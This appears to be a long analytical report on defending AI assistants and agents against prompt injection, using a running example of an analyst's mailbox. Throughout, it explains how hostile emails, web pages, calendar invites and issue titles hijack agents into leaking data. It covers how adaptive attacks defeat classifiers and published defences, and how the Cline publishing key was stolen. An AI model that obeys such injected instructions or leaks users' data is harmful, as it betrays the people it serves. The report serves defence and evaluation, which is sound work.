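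Anthropic's "prompt injection probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger version of Shade, they greatly reduced the share of attempts that succeeded but barely changed the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | With probes | Scenarios broken without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
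| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

*Anthropic's results in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario and the models' extended reasoning turned on.*

With the probes on, Opus 5 would be about five times harder for an attacker to break in one attempt, but an attacker with 200 attempts would get through in every scenario with or without them. The probes worked better against the weaker version of Shade, where they cut the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded from 27 to 11.

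Several layers can work better than one. In the browsing test, Anthropic combined the probes with a second classifier that checks what the model is about to do, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Meta's LlamaFirewall also pairs an input classifier with a program that audits the agent's behaviour. VentureBeat reports that LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. Current models have long been trained on attacks of that kind, so a good score on AgentDojo is now a minimum requirement.

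A classifier can also look better than it is if its developer tests it against a single known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that stops a particular jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic had good reason to block this jailbreak, which had led to American export controls on the model. But the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier stops attackers who switch to another method.

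### What the defences cost

A model can also resist an injection by ignoring too much of the text. *SecFid* measures this with 1,168 examples and 48 combinations of model and defence. It scores each combination on security (whether the model avoided carrying out an instruction in the text) and fidelity (whether it kept the content it should have). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% for security but 67.7% for fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.4% for security and 90.4% for fidelity. The most secure defences lost between a quarter and a half of the content they should have kept, and no combination was best on both measures.

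In the analyst's mailbox, the lost content might be the supplier's request to forward an invoice to accounts. The assistant should not forward the invoice unless the analyst asks, but its summary should mention the request. If attack success rate were the only measure, leaving the request out would improve the assistant's score, and an assistant that summarised nothing would get a perfect 0%.

Customers press developers to block fewer requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If fewer blocks also mean that fewer requests go to Opus 4.8, the change could even make the product more resistant to prompt injection.

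### When the attacker knows the defence

Researchers usually test a proposed defence on existing attacks, which were not designed to get around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

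The researchers gave general methods, such as automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, enough time and feedback to find attacks that worked, and did not need a new trick for every defence. The same thing had happened years earlier in image recognition, where researchers kept publishing defences against doctored pictures and others kept breaking them soon afterwards.

The result is strong evidence against the original near-zero figures, but weaker evidence about what a company should expect, because an outsider who sends one email and can't see the assistant's replies can't search in this way. An outsider can get closer by buying a subscription to the same product, setting up a mailbox and practising there before writing to the analyst. Cato's researchers had AI agents do this kind of work against Copilot.

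Developers have since changed how they test. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in warning that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it will now use the stronger Shade attacker as its main coding test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by practising against each other. OpenAI uses the weaknesses this attacker finds to strengthen models before their wider release. It built GPT-Red partly because its latest models had "saturated" the common robustness tests, meaning they scored too well for the tests to show further progress.

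Self-play should help with the problem that Nasr and colleagues exposed, since the attacks keep changing as the model learns. But an automated attacker may keep finding variations of one idea. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. If that holds generally, the number of attacks used in training is a poor guide to how well a model will resist new ones.

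Changes to the model's design, such as the one Shilov and colleagues tried, also look promising. But no defence tested so far has, on its own, kept the success rate of a determined adaptive attacker near zero.

### Will better models be enough?

The reason for optimism is how fast the rates have fallen. On FrontierBreach, the rate for xAI's Grok dropped from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's rate is 7.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 33.3%, though the two belong to different model lines as well as different generations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. When Opus 5 came out, no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that the problem might be solved for browsers.

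Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Anthropic's later browser test found a rate of 2.09% for the same model without safeguards. After Gray Swan trained a better attacker for coding, 91% of attempts against this model succeeded. A low rate may mean that a model is robust or that nobody has yet attacked it hard enough, and it takes stronger attacks to tell which.

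More capable models are not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, yet it obeyed least often in both coding tests and in the browsing test before Anthropic added safeguards. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse on FrontierBreach than Kimi K3. Developers seem to make models resistant by working on resistance specifically, and that resistance can be lost in the next version.

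The opposing claim is that a defense will eventually fail against a persistent attacker if attacks succeed at any rate above zero. This is mathematically correct if the attempts are independent and the attacker can keep making them without penalty. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 693 attempts, and many attackers could easily make that many.

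But the claim leaves out what happens to failed attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker noticed and shut out. The attacker continues until one or the other happens, and the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If d is zero, the attacker's overall chance of success is 1 for any p above zero, which is the pessimists' case. If d is 5%, the attacker eventually succeeds about 17% of the time when p is 1%, and about 2% of the time when p is 0.1%. With these invented values, a tenfold reduction in p cuts the attacker's overall chance by a factor of more than eight. Better training therefore helps a company much more if it notices failed attacks than if it never looks for them.

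An attacker who doesn't care which company's assistant obeys can avoid most of the risk of being noticed. Anthropic points out that an outsider can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an average of about 100 assistants would obey an email sent to 100,000 mailboxes, and no single company would see more than a few attempts. The vendor has a much better chance of noticing because its servers process all of them.

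## Limiting what an obeyed instruction can do

When an assistant obeys instructions in a hostile email, the damage depends on what the assistant can read and where it can send data. A company can limit both without improving the model.

### Permissions, connectors and outbound traffic

The analyst's assistant needs a week of mail to write its summary. If its connector covers only the inbox, the assistant can't fetch the acquisition contract from the analyst's files even if it obeys an instruction to do so, though it could still find the contract if someone had attached it to an email. This applies least privilege to the task as well as to the person. The drawback is that the assistant can't answer a question about the contract next week unless someone widens its access again.

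Removing a connector often takes away both secrets the assistant could read and a place it could write them. If employees need the connector, an administrator may still be able to make it read-only. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, recommend separate accounts for reading and writing, and individual sign-ins instead of a shared administrator's key.

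A company can also block outbound traffic except to approved destinations, which stops an agent's program from contacting the outsider's server directly. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the company permits email, a hijacked agent can put the secret in a plausible email. Approved services can also pass data on, as Bing did in the Copilot attacks. The block may not work at all, as Cato found with Copilot's sandbox. Administrators therefore have to test the block and check what each approved service will fetch or forward.

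### Keeping credentials out of the context

If an employee pastes a credential, such as a login key, into a chat, the product may copy it into the conversation history, logs and saved memories. An attacker can then use a hostile instruction to request it from the model. A credential vault keeps keys outside the model's context, as OpenAI does with the tokens for its apps. The model names the connector to use, and separate software adds the key only to requests for the service it belongs to.

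On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a vault of this kind made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran code where an agent's programs would run and made 16 checks, all of which gave the results they had set beforehand as expected. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code never held the key. They found no key in the program's settings or in the usual places on disk. They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and no key came back.

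A second connector, to an economic data service, leaked nothing but didn't work, because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The researchers report this as a warning that storing keys centrally doesn't ensure they are configured correctly.

Sixteen checks by the product's maker show that the mechanism worked that day, but reveal little about how it would withstand a skilled attacker. The researchers' scores for eight threats are more useful because they show what a vault leaves unsolved. Each threat was scored from 1 to 25 before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but the score for a connector with too much access only fell from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A vault protects the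 key to the company's files, but doesn't stop a hijacked agent from fetching a contract through the connector. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent may take.

### Asking a person first

Many products ask the user for approval before doing anything consequential. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor can read without approval but needs it for other tool calls. If the analyst carefully read a request to email the contract to a stranger, they would refuse it and the attack would fail.

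People often don't read approval requests properly. After enough interruptions they start approving actions without thinking, which security researchers call confirmation fatigue. An analyst who approves 20 actions a day, 250 days a year, and meets one hostile request a year sees about 5,000 harmless requests for each hostile one, so approving has almost always been right.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends human approval for sensitive actions in every agent, but warns that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe ones. Even careful people make this kind of mistake. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

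An approval request can also leave out what the user needs to see, as Cursor's approval window did when it hid the stolen keys. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from and whether the source is trusted. In their experiments, they assume that a person would stop every harmful action, so their results can't show how often people, such as a tired analyst, would approve one.

### Meta's Rule of Two

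Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a limit for agents until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule draws on the lethal trifecta but is broader, because C also covers changes that send no data anywhere, such as deleting a record.

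Meta applies the rule to an email agent in three ways. Without A, the agent reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it has no real private data, so it is useful for testing but of little use for running a mailbox. Without C, it reads everything but sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The third option would suit the analyst best, since the assistant can still summarise a stranger's message.

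Restricting C properly means limiting which web addresses an agent can open, as well as removing its ability to send messages. The travel assistant in Meta's example opens only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed. This restriction would have blocked the Rovo attack, in which the agent put company documents into an address and opened it.

An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A hostile instruction from the web could still distort its answer but couldn't make the agent send anything out.

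Meta counts a fresh context as a new session, but a company would have to apply the rule to all sessions that share a memory, as with the trifecta. Meta also warns that an agent can comply with the rule and still give false answers, or leak data because a user approved an action without reading the warning.

### Six ways to constrain an agent

The Rule of Two limits which abilities an agent may combine, but a developer can also control how untrusted text influences each ability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers at IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose more limited agents built on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

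| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and gives a limited answer | Make a document give a false answer about itself |
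| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify a value the plan depends on, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which other software runs | Alter data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence which data the software looks up |

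*The patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.*

In the researchers' example of map-reduce, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same result by writing a fake invoice. The instructions can't make the agent collect other documents.

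Context minimisation is mainly a defence against the user. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to win a huge discount. The software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message so that the model doesn't see it when writing the reply.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, writes the agent's plan as a program and adds checks on the data. Suppose the analyst asks the assistant to send the draft contract to the company's lawyer, whose address is somewhere in this week's mail.

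1. A *privileged* model receives the analyst's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the week's mail, find the lawyer's address in it, fetch the contract, and send the contract to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables, whose contents the privileged model doesn't see.
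3. When the program needs the address, it calls a *quarantined* model, which reads the mail but has no tools. This model can only return a value, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter gives every value labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels, so an address found in untrusted mail is also untrusted.
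5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and the interpreter goes ahead only if the policy allows the call.

Willison had proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, without the labels and policies. Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in that version, which Willison explains in his account of CaMeL. The outsider's email could get the quarantined model to return the outsider's address instead of the lawyer's. The program would then carry out the steps the analyst wanted but send the contract to the wrong person.

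In CaMeL, the policy can catch the substitution. Let R be the set of people who would receive a value d, and L(d) the set of people allowed to read it. A policy against leaks can require

R ⊆ L(d)

which means that every recipient must be someone who may read the value. If the contract's permitted readers are the analyst, the finance director and the lawyer, the policy refuses to send it to the outsider. The outcome doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was, because no language model makes this decision.

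The original request, to summarise the week's mail, is safer still. The program fetches the mail, has the quarantined model summarise it and shows the result to the analyst. It contains no step that opens the contract or sends a message, and the outsider's email can't add one.

This protection still depends on accurate labels and a sensible policy. As Willison describes it, the system can ask the user to approve an unfamiliar address instead of refusing it. A company that chooses this option for the contract relies on the analyst to notice a wrong address.

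### Why the summary can still be false

The outsider's email can still affect what the quarantined model writes. It might make the summary leave out a complaint from a supplier, or add a false security notice like the one in the bunq attack. The policy does not block this, because showing text to the analyst sends nothing outside the company.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limit in Microsoft's design, FIDES, where a hostile email could cause the assistant to produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could reject any content derived from untrusted text, but then the assistant couldn't pass on any summary of a stranger's email.

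A false summary can also lead to a leak later. Suppose it gives the outsider's address as the lawyer's new one, and the analyst copies that address into the next request. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so the copied address would lose its untrusted label. A rule based on permitted readers would still stop the contract from being sent, but a rule that checked only whether the address was trusted would not.

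A similar problem can arise between agents without any help from the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one agent hands work to others and CaMeL protects each agent. Untrusted data from one agent could become part of a request that another agent trusted. On a multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to 0.0% when the researchers kept instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents. Even the 0.2% matters to a buyer because it shows that the whole system wasn't secure, although every agent had a secure design.

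### How FIDES differs

FIDES gives data an integrity label, which records whether they are trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read them. Combined data carry the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is also untrusted.

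FIDES's planning model chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL commits to a whole program in advance. The software keeps untrusted results in variables, outside the planner's context. The planner can open a variable if it needs its contents, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.

The planner can also have a quarantined model choose its answer from a fixed set of options. Suppose the analyst asks the assistant to check the latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. A hostile email could cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight carries at most three.

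These restrictions don't track everything. FIDES controls direct flows of data, but someone who sees the agent's actions may still infer something from them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking through which secret or untrusted information could lose its label. They built an alternative whose tracking rules have computer-checked proofs. Even there, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had changed the file. Labels can't distinguish a genuine payment instruction from a false one if the user has authorised the agent to follow the file.

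### What the protection costs

The best evidence on how much these defenses reduce an agent's usefulness comes from AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks across office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. When Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks. FIDES reduced this to 21 without policy checks and to zero with them. A basic agent with policy checks also had no successful injections, but it completed far fewer tasks in three of the four settings.

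| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

*Share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs, from Costa and colleagues. The injection counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.*

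FIDES allows some tasks that simple checks would block, but the remaining loss in completed tasks is large. Part of that loss came from GPT-4o's trouble handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL on the same benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL also completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Both papers present rival systems, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and it may be able to complete more tasks than they report.

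Garby and colleagues also have a rival system, but their reruns of the banking tasks are more informative because they tested CaMeL with and without its policies. Across two models, CaMeL completed 66 of 96 task runs without policies and 36 of 96 with them. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed security runs without policies, and none in 588 with them.

In this test, keeping untrusted text away from the planning model stopped nearly every attack. The policies stopped the last few but also reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Companies still need the policies, though. In about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the program for the task would not normally contain the steps the attack needed, so nearly all of these attacks failed even without policies. Two still succeeded because the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions, and the planning model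 wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked. AgentDojo is also older than CaMeL, so its attacks weren't designed to get around CaMeL. An adaptive attacker would target the values that a program uses, such as the lawyer's address, and the policies are needed against such attacks.

A strict policy can block harmless office tasks. If only the analyst and the sender may read each of 40 emails, then only the analyst may read a summary of all 40, and the assistant couldn't send it to the analyst's manager. Kolluri and colleagues use a looser rule that also allows a message when the decision to send it came from a trusted context, so the analyst's explicit request would be enough.

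CaMeL can also waste work, because it checks each action only when the program reaches it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent that investigates an alert at length before the policy refuses its last step because it lacks the required approval. The paper's extension of CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs and asks the planning model to repair it if it fails the check. The extension can also enforce requirements that CaMeL can't easily express, such as that the agent must eventually close or escalate every incident it opens.

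*Kairos* suggests that a defense need not greatly reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. With one model, its protected agent completed 84.6% of them, compared with 87.0% for an undefended agent. The gap was larger on open-ended tasks under attack, where the protected agent completed 37.1% and the undefended one 55.5%.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

One objection is that these designs suit only predictable work. An agent can plan how to summarise a mailbox before reading it, but if the analyst asks it to complete everything on a to-do list, it can't know the steps until it has read the list.

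Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. It did in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. The objection is therefore much weaker for an assistant that mostly finds and summarises documents than for one that carries out instructions it finds in them. Real office work is probably less tidy than the benchmark, whose designers had to write tasks that a program could mark.

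In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, which is a harder case. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action, but they had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

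That is a smaller loss than the objection implies, but a company would still notice it. Attackers can also exploit the extra branches. They can't add a new action, but they can use text or pictures on the screen to mislead the agent into taking the wrong planned branch. Ordinary policies help little because the same "click here" action might close a notice or open a hostile site.

Kolluri and colleagues, who mostly work at Microsoft, argue that earlier studies overstated the drawbacks of protecting agents. Those studies compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking. A cautious company would make the unprotected agent ask for approval before every consequential action. Compared with that arrangement, labels can save work, because the protected agent asks only when an action might break the policy.

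In tests on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before each consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without needing approval. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES, finished 59.1%. Prudentia's planner has access to the policies and tries to avoid actions that would need approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a source once instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten harmless jobs, one approval replaces ten, which should reduce fatigue. But if the user mistakenly vouches for a hostile email, that one approval can allow ten harmful actions.

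I think the comparison is fair for companies that actually require approval, but it favors the protected agents too much for companies that don't. The objection is strongest for an agent told to "deal with my mail", because its instructions are in the untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the penalty from their design tended to shrink as models improved. Better models help with planning, but they still can't plan steps that depend on an email they haven't read.

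### Restricted modes: OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Vendors can also turn off the features that send data out. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced such a setting on 13 February for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. It extended the setting to personal and self-serve business accounts from 4 June. OpenAI intends it for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

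Lockdown Mode replaces live web browsing with saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads for data analysis, stops code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor from using the network, and restricts pictures in answers. These limits leave fewer channels for exfiltration, but users lose current search results, long research reports and an agent that can act on websites. They can still upload files and generate images.

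In terms of Meta's rule, Lockdown Mode leaves A and B largely in place and restricts C. If the analyst has connected a mailbox and files, the outsider's email could still get ChatGPT to look for the contract. ChatGPT would have far fewer ways to send the contract out, but it could still give the analyst a false answer. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges the risk of false answers and doesn't guarantee that data can't leak.

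Connectors are the main gap for companies. In employer-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, because some essential work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against enabling any untrusted app, or any write action whose result an attacker might see. It considers reading from trusted apps less risky, though the data they supply may be what an attacker wants. If an administrator lets the analyst's assistant send mail to any address, an injected instruction could again make it email the contract to an attacker.

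On personal and self-serve business accounts, users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and they may be tempted to when a search result is out of date. In managed workspaces, administrators apply it through a role they assign to employees. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a company that also uses Codex has to restrict it separately.

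## How much harm there has been in practice

Defences such as Lockdown Mode and CaMeL make an assistant less useful. Whether they are worth using depends partly on how often people have actually stolen data through AI assistants.

### Four kinds of evidence

Reports about prompt injection mix up four kinds of evidence:

- A *laboratory result*: researchers attack a system they set up themselves.
- A *flaw shown in a live product*: researchers attack a product that customers use, but with their own accounts and data.
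- An *attempt in the wild*: somebody outside a research project puts hostile text where real AI tools may read it.
- A *confirmed loss*: confidential data reached someone who should not have it, and the organisation concerned or another credible party has confirmed this.

An attack that works in a laboratory may not work against a commercial product. Even if a product has a flaw, thieves may never have used it. An attempted attack may also never have reached an AI tool.

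*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, written by Gibney for the security company Forcepoint, describes a laboratory result and labels it as one. Gibney isolated a single email summariser with no guardrails, set the criteria for success in advance, and ran clean and hostile emails through it. The hidden instructions took over every run. This result is good evidence about unprotected summarisers but little evidence about Copilot.

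Most of the record consists of flaws in live products, including EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak and the flaw exploited in the attack on Rovo. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) says that Johann Rehberger published a report a day on tools such as ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in the first half of August 2025. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) explains that in January 2026, a hostile email could make the email assistant Superhuman send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's online form. The same month, Miggo Security showed that a calendar invitation could get Google's Gemini to write summaries of private meetings into a new event. In November, *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that researchers could steal conversations from Meta's assistant. The vendors fixed or mitigated these last three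 flaws.

Databases of AI incidents don't always distinguish thefts from researchers' tests. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a monitor that uses AI to help sort news, classes flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce as an incident with direct harm because they "were exploited in practice". That phrase could also describe what researchers do when they test a product, so anyone who counts such entries as thefts will greatly overcount them.

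### Hostile text on the public web

In April 2026, two companies reported on prompt injections they had found on real websites. Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each. This search mostly turned up articles about prompt injection. Google then had Gemini judge whether the text seemed out of place on its page, and had people check the results.

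Much of what remained was harmless or merely self-interested. Some website authors played pranks on AI assistants, some added guidance for AI summaries, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business or stay off the site. Only a small number of pages contained prompts meant to steal data, and Google's example was a website author's experiment. Other pages contained prompts meant to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025.

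The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence of growing interest, and it isn't evidence that theft is increasing. Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be a few dozen pages. It also doesn't state whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot, which can vary by half.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents Forcepoint's findings in more alarming terms. Forcepoint searched for four common phrases and analysed ten live pages. Two were meant to get money out of an AI agent, one of which specified a $5,000 payment. One was meant to delete files, and another to send the agent to a site's administration page. Two were mainly meant to make the AI refuse to answer, and three to steer what it wrote or recommended. Only one was meant to obtain a login key, and its text also mentions a "flag",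 the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using these injections as weapons, and that templates shared between sites point to organised tooling. People copying a joke from one another would also produce shared templates. Two of the ten pages contain instructions to write a poem about corn and to mention cows repeatedly. The post does not identify any victim, or any agent that followed the instructions on any of the pages.

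A month earlier, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, had described a more plainly criminal case. A scam ad for "military" glasses had hidden text on its page instructing an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real ad-checking system.

These scans probably undercount skilled attacks. They search for stock phrases, but the EchoLeak email read like a message to a colleague, and the pages that fooled GPT-4o in Rahman and Kim's tests looked like routine work. Google acknowledges that its method might miss uncommon wordings. The attacks found are therefore unsophisticated partly because of how the scans search. The scans also cover only public web pages, so they would miss the email that the outsider would send to get the analyst's acquisition contract.

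Some commentary went well beyond what the companies had found. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) cites both reports as showing that attackers now use injection against working AI systems and that data and credentials have been stolen as a result. Google reported neither kind of theft. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data-security products.

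### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have started to sell software that writes prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, web pages and calendar invitations with hidden instructions. The invitations are the most worrying for a company, because they can appear in the victim's calendar without being accepted, and an assistant may then read them when it summarises the day. In Proofpoint's example, the hidden text contains instructions to upload data and then delete the instructions themselves.

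Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files as intended. It had not seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or on a large scale. An advertised price also doesn't show how many people have paid it.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was among the reports that spread news of the tools in August, but it relies on Proofpoint's findings and adds no second observation. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, offers some independent context. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum posts from people who want to hire or work with AI specialists, but so far only a limited number of criminals use generative AI in their deception.

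Some people already use injection for purposes other than stealing company files. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put an injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. One of the clearest attempts to get private data out of agents came from a large, legitimate company, Alibaba. In December, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the company's cloud business had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

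### Confirmed losses

The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains one confirmed loss in which the thief probably used prompt injection. The thief took a software publishing key, not documents. In a larger case at Meta, attackers hijacked thousands of accounts, but probably without prompt injection or a jailbreak. No company appears to have confirmed that an outsider used prompt injection to steal its mail, files or customer records.

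The key belonged to Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that in December 2025 the company set up an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone can file on its public GitHub project. The agent could run commands, and an attacker could put instructions in a report's title, which *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) also describes. The agent had no access to the publishing keys, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly process that released new versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant altered files in the cache, and the release process, which had the keys, would run them that night.

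The researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its keys, the company deleted the wrong one. It checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the exposed key still worked. On 17 February, somebody used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers. That version was available for about eight hours.

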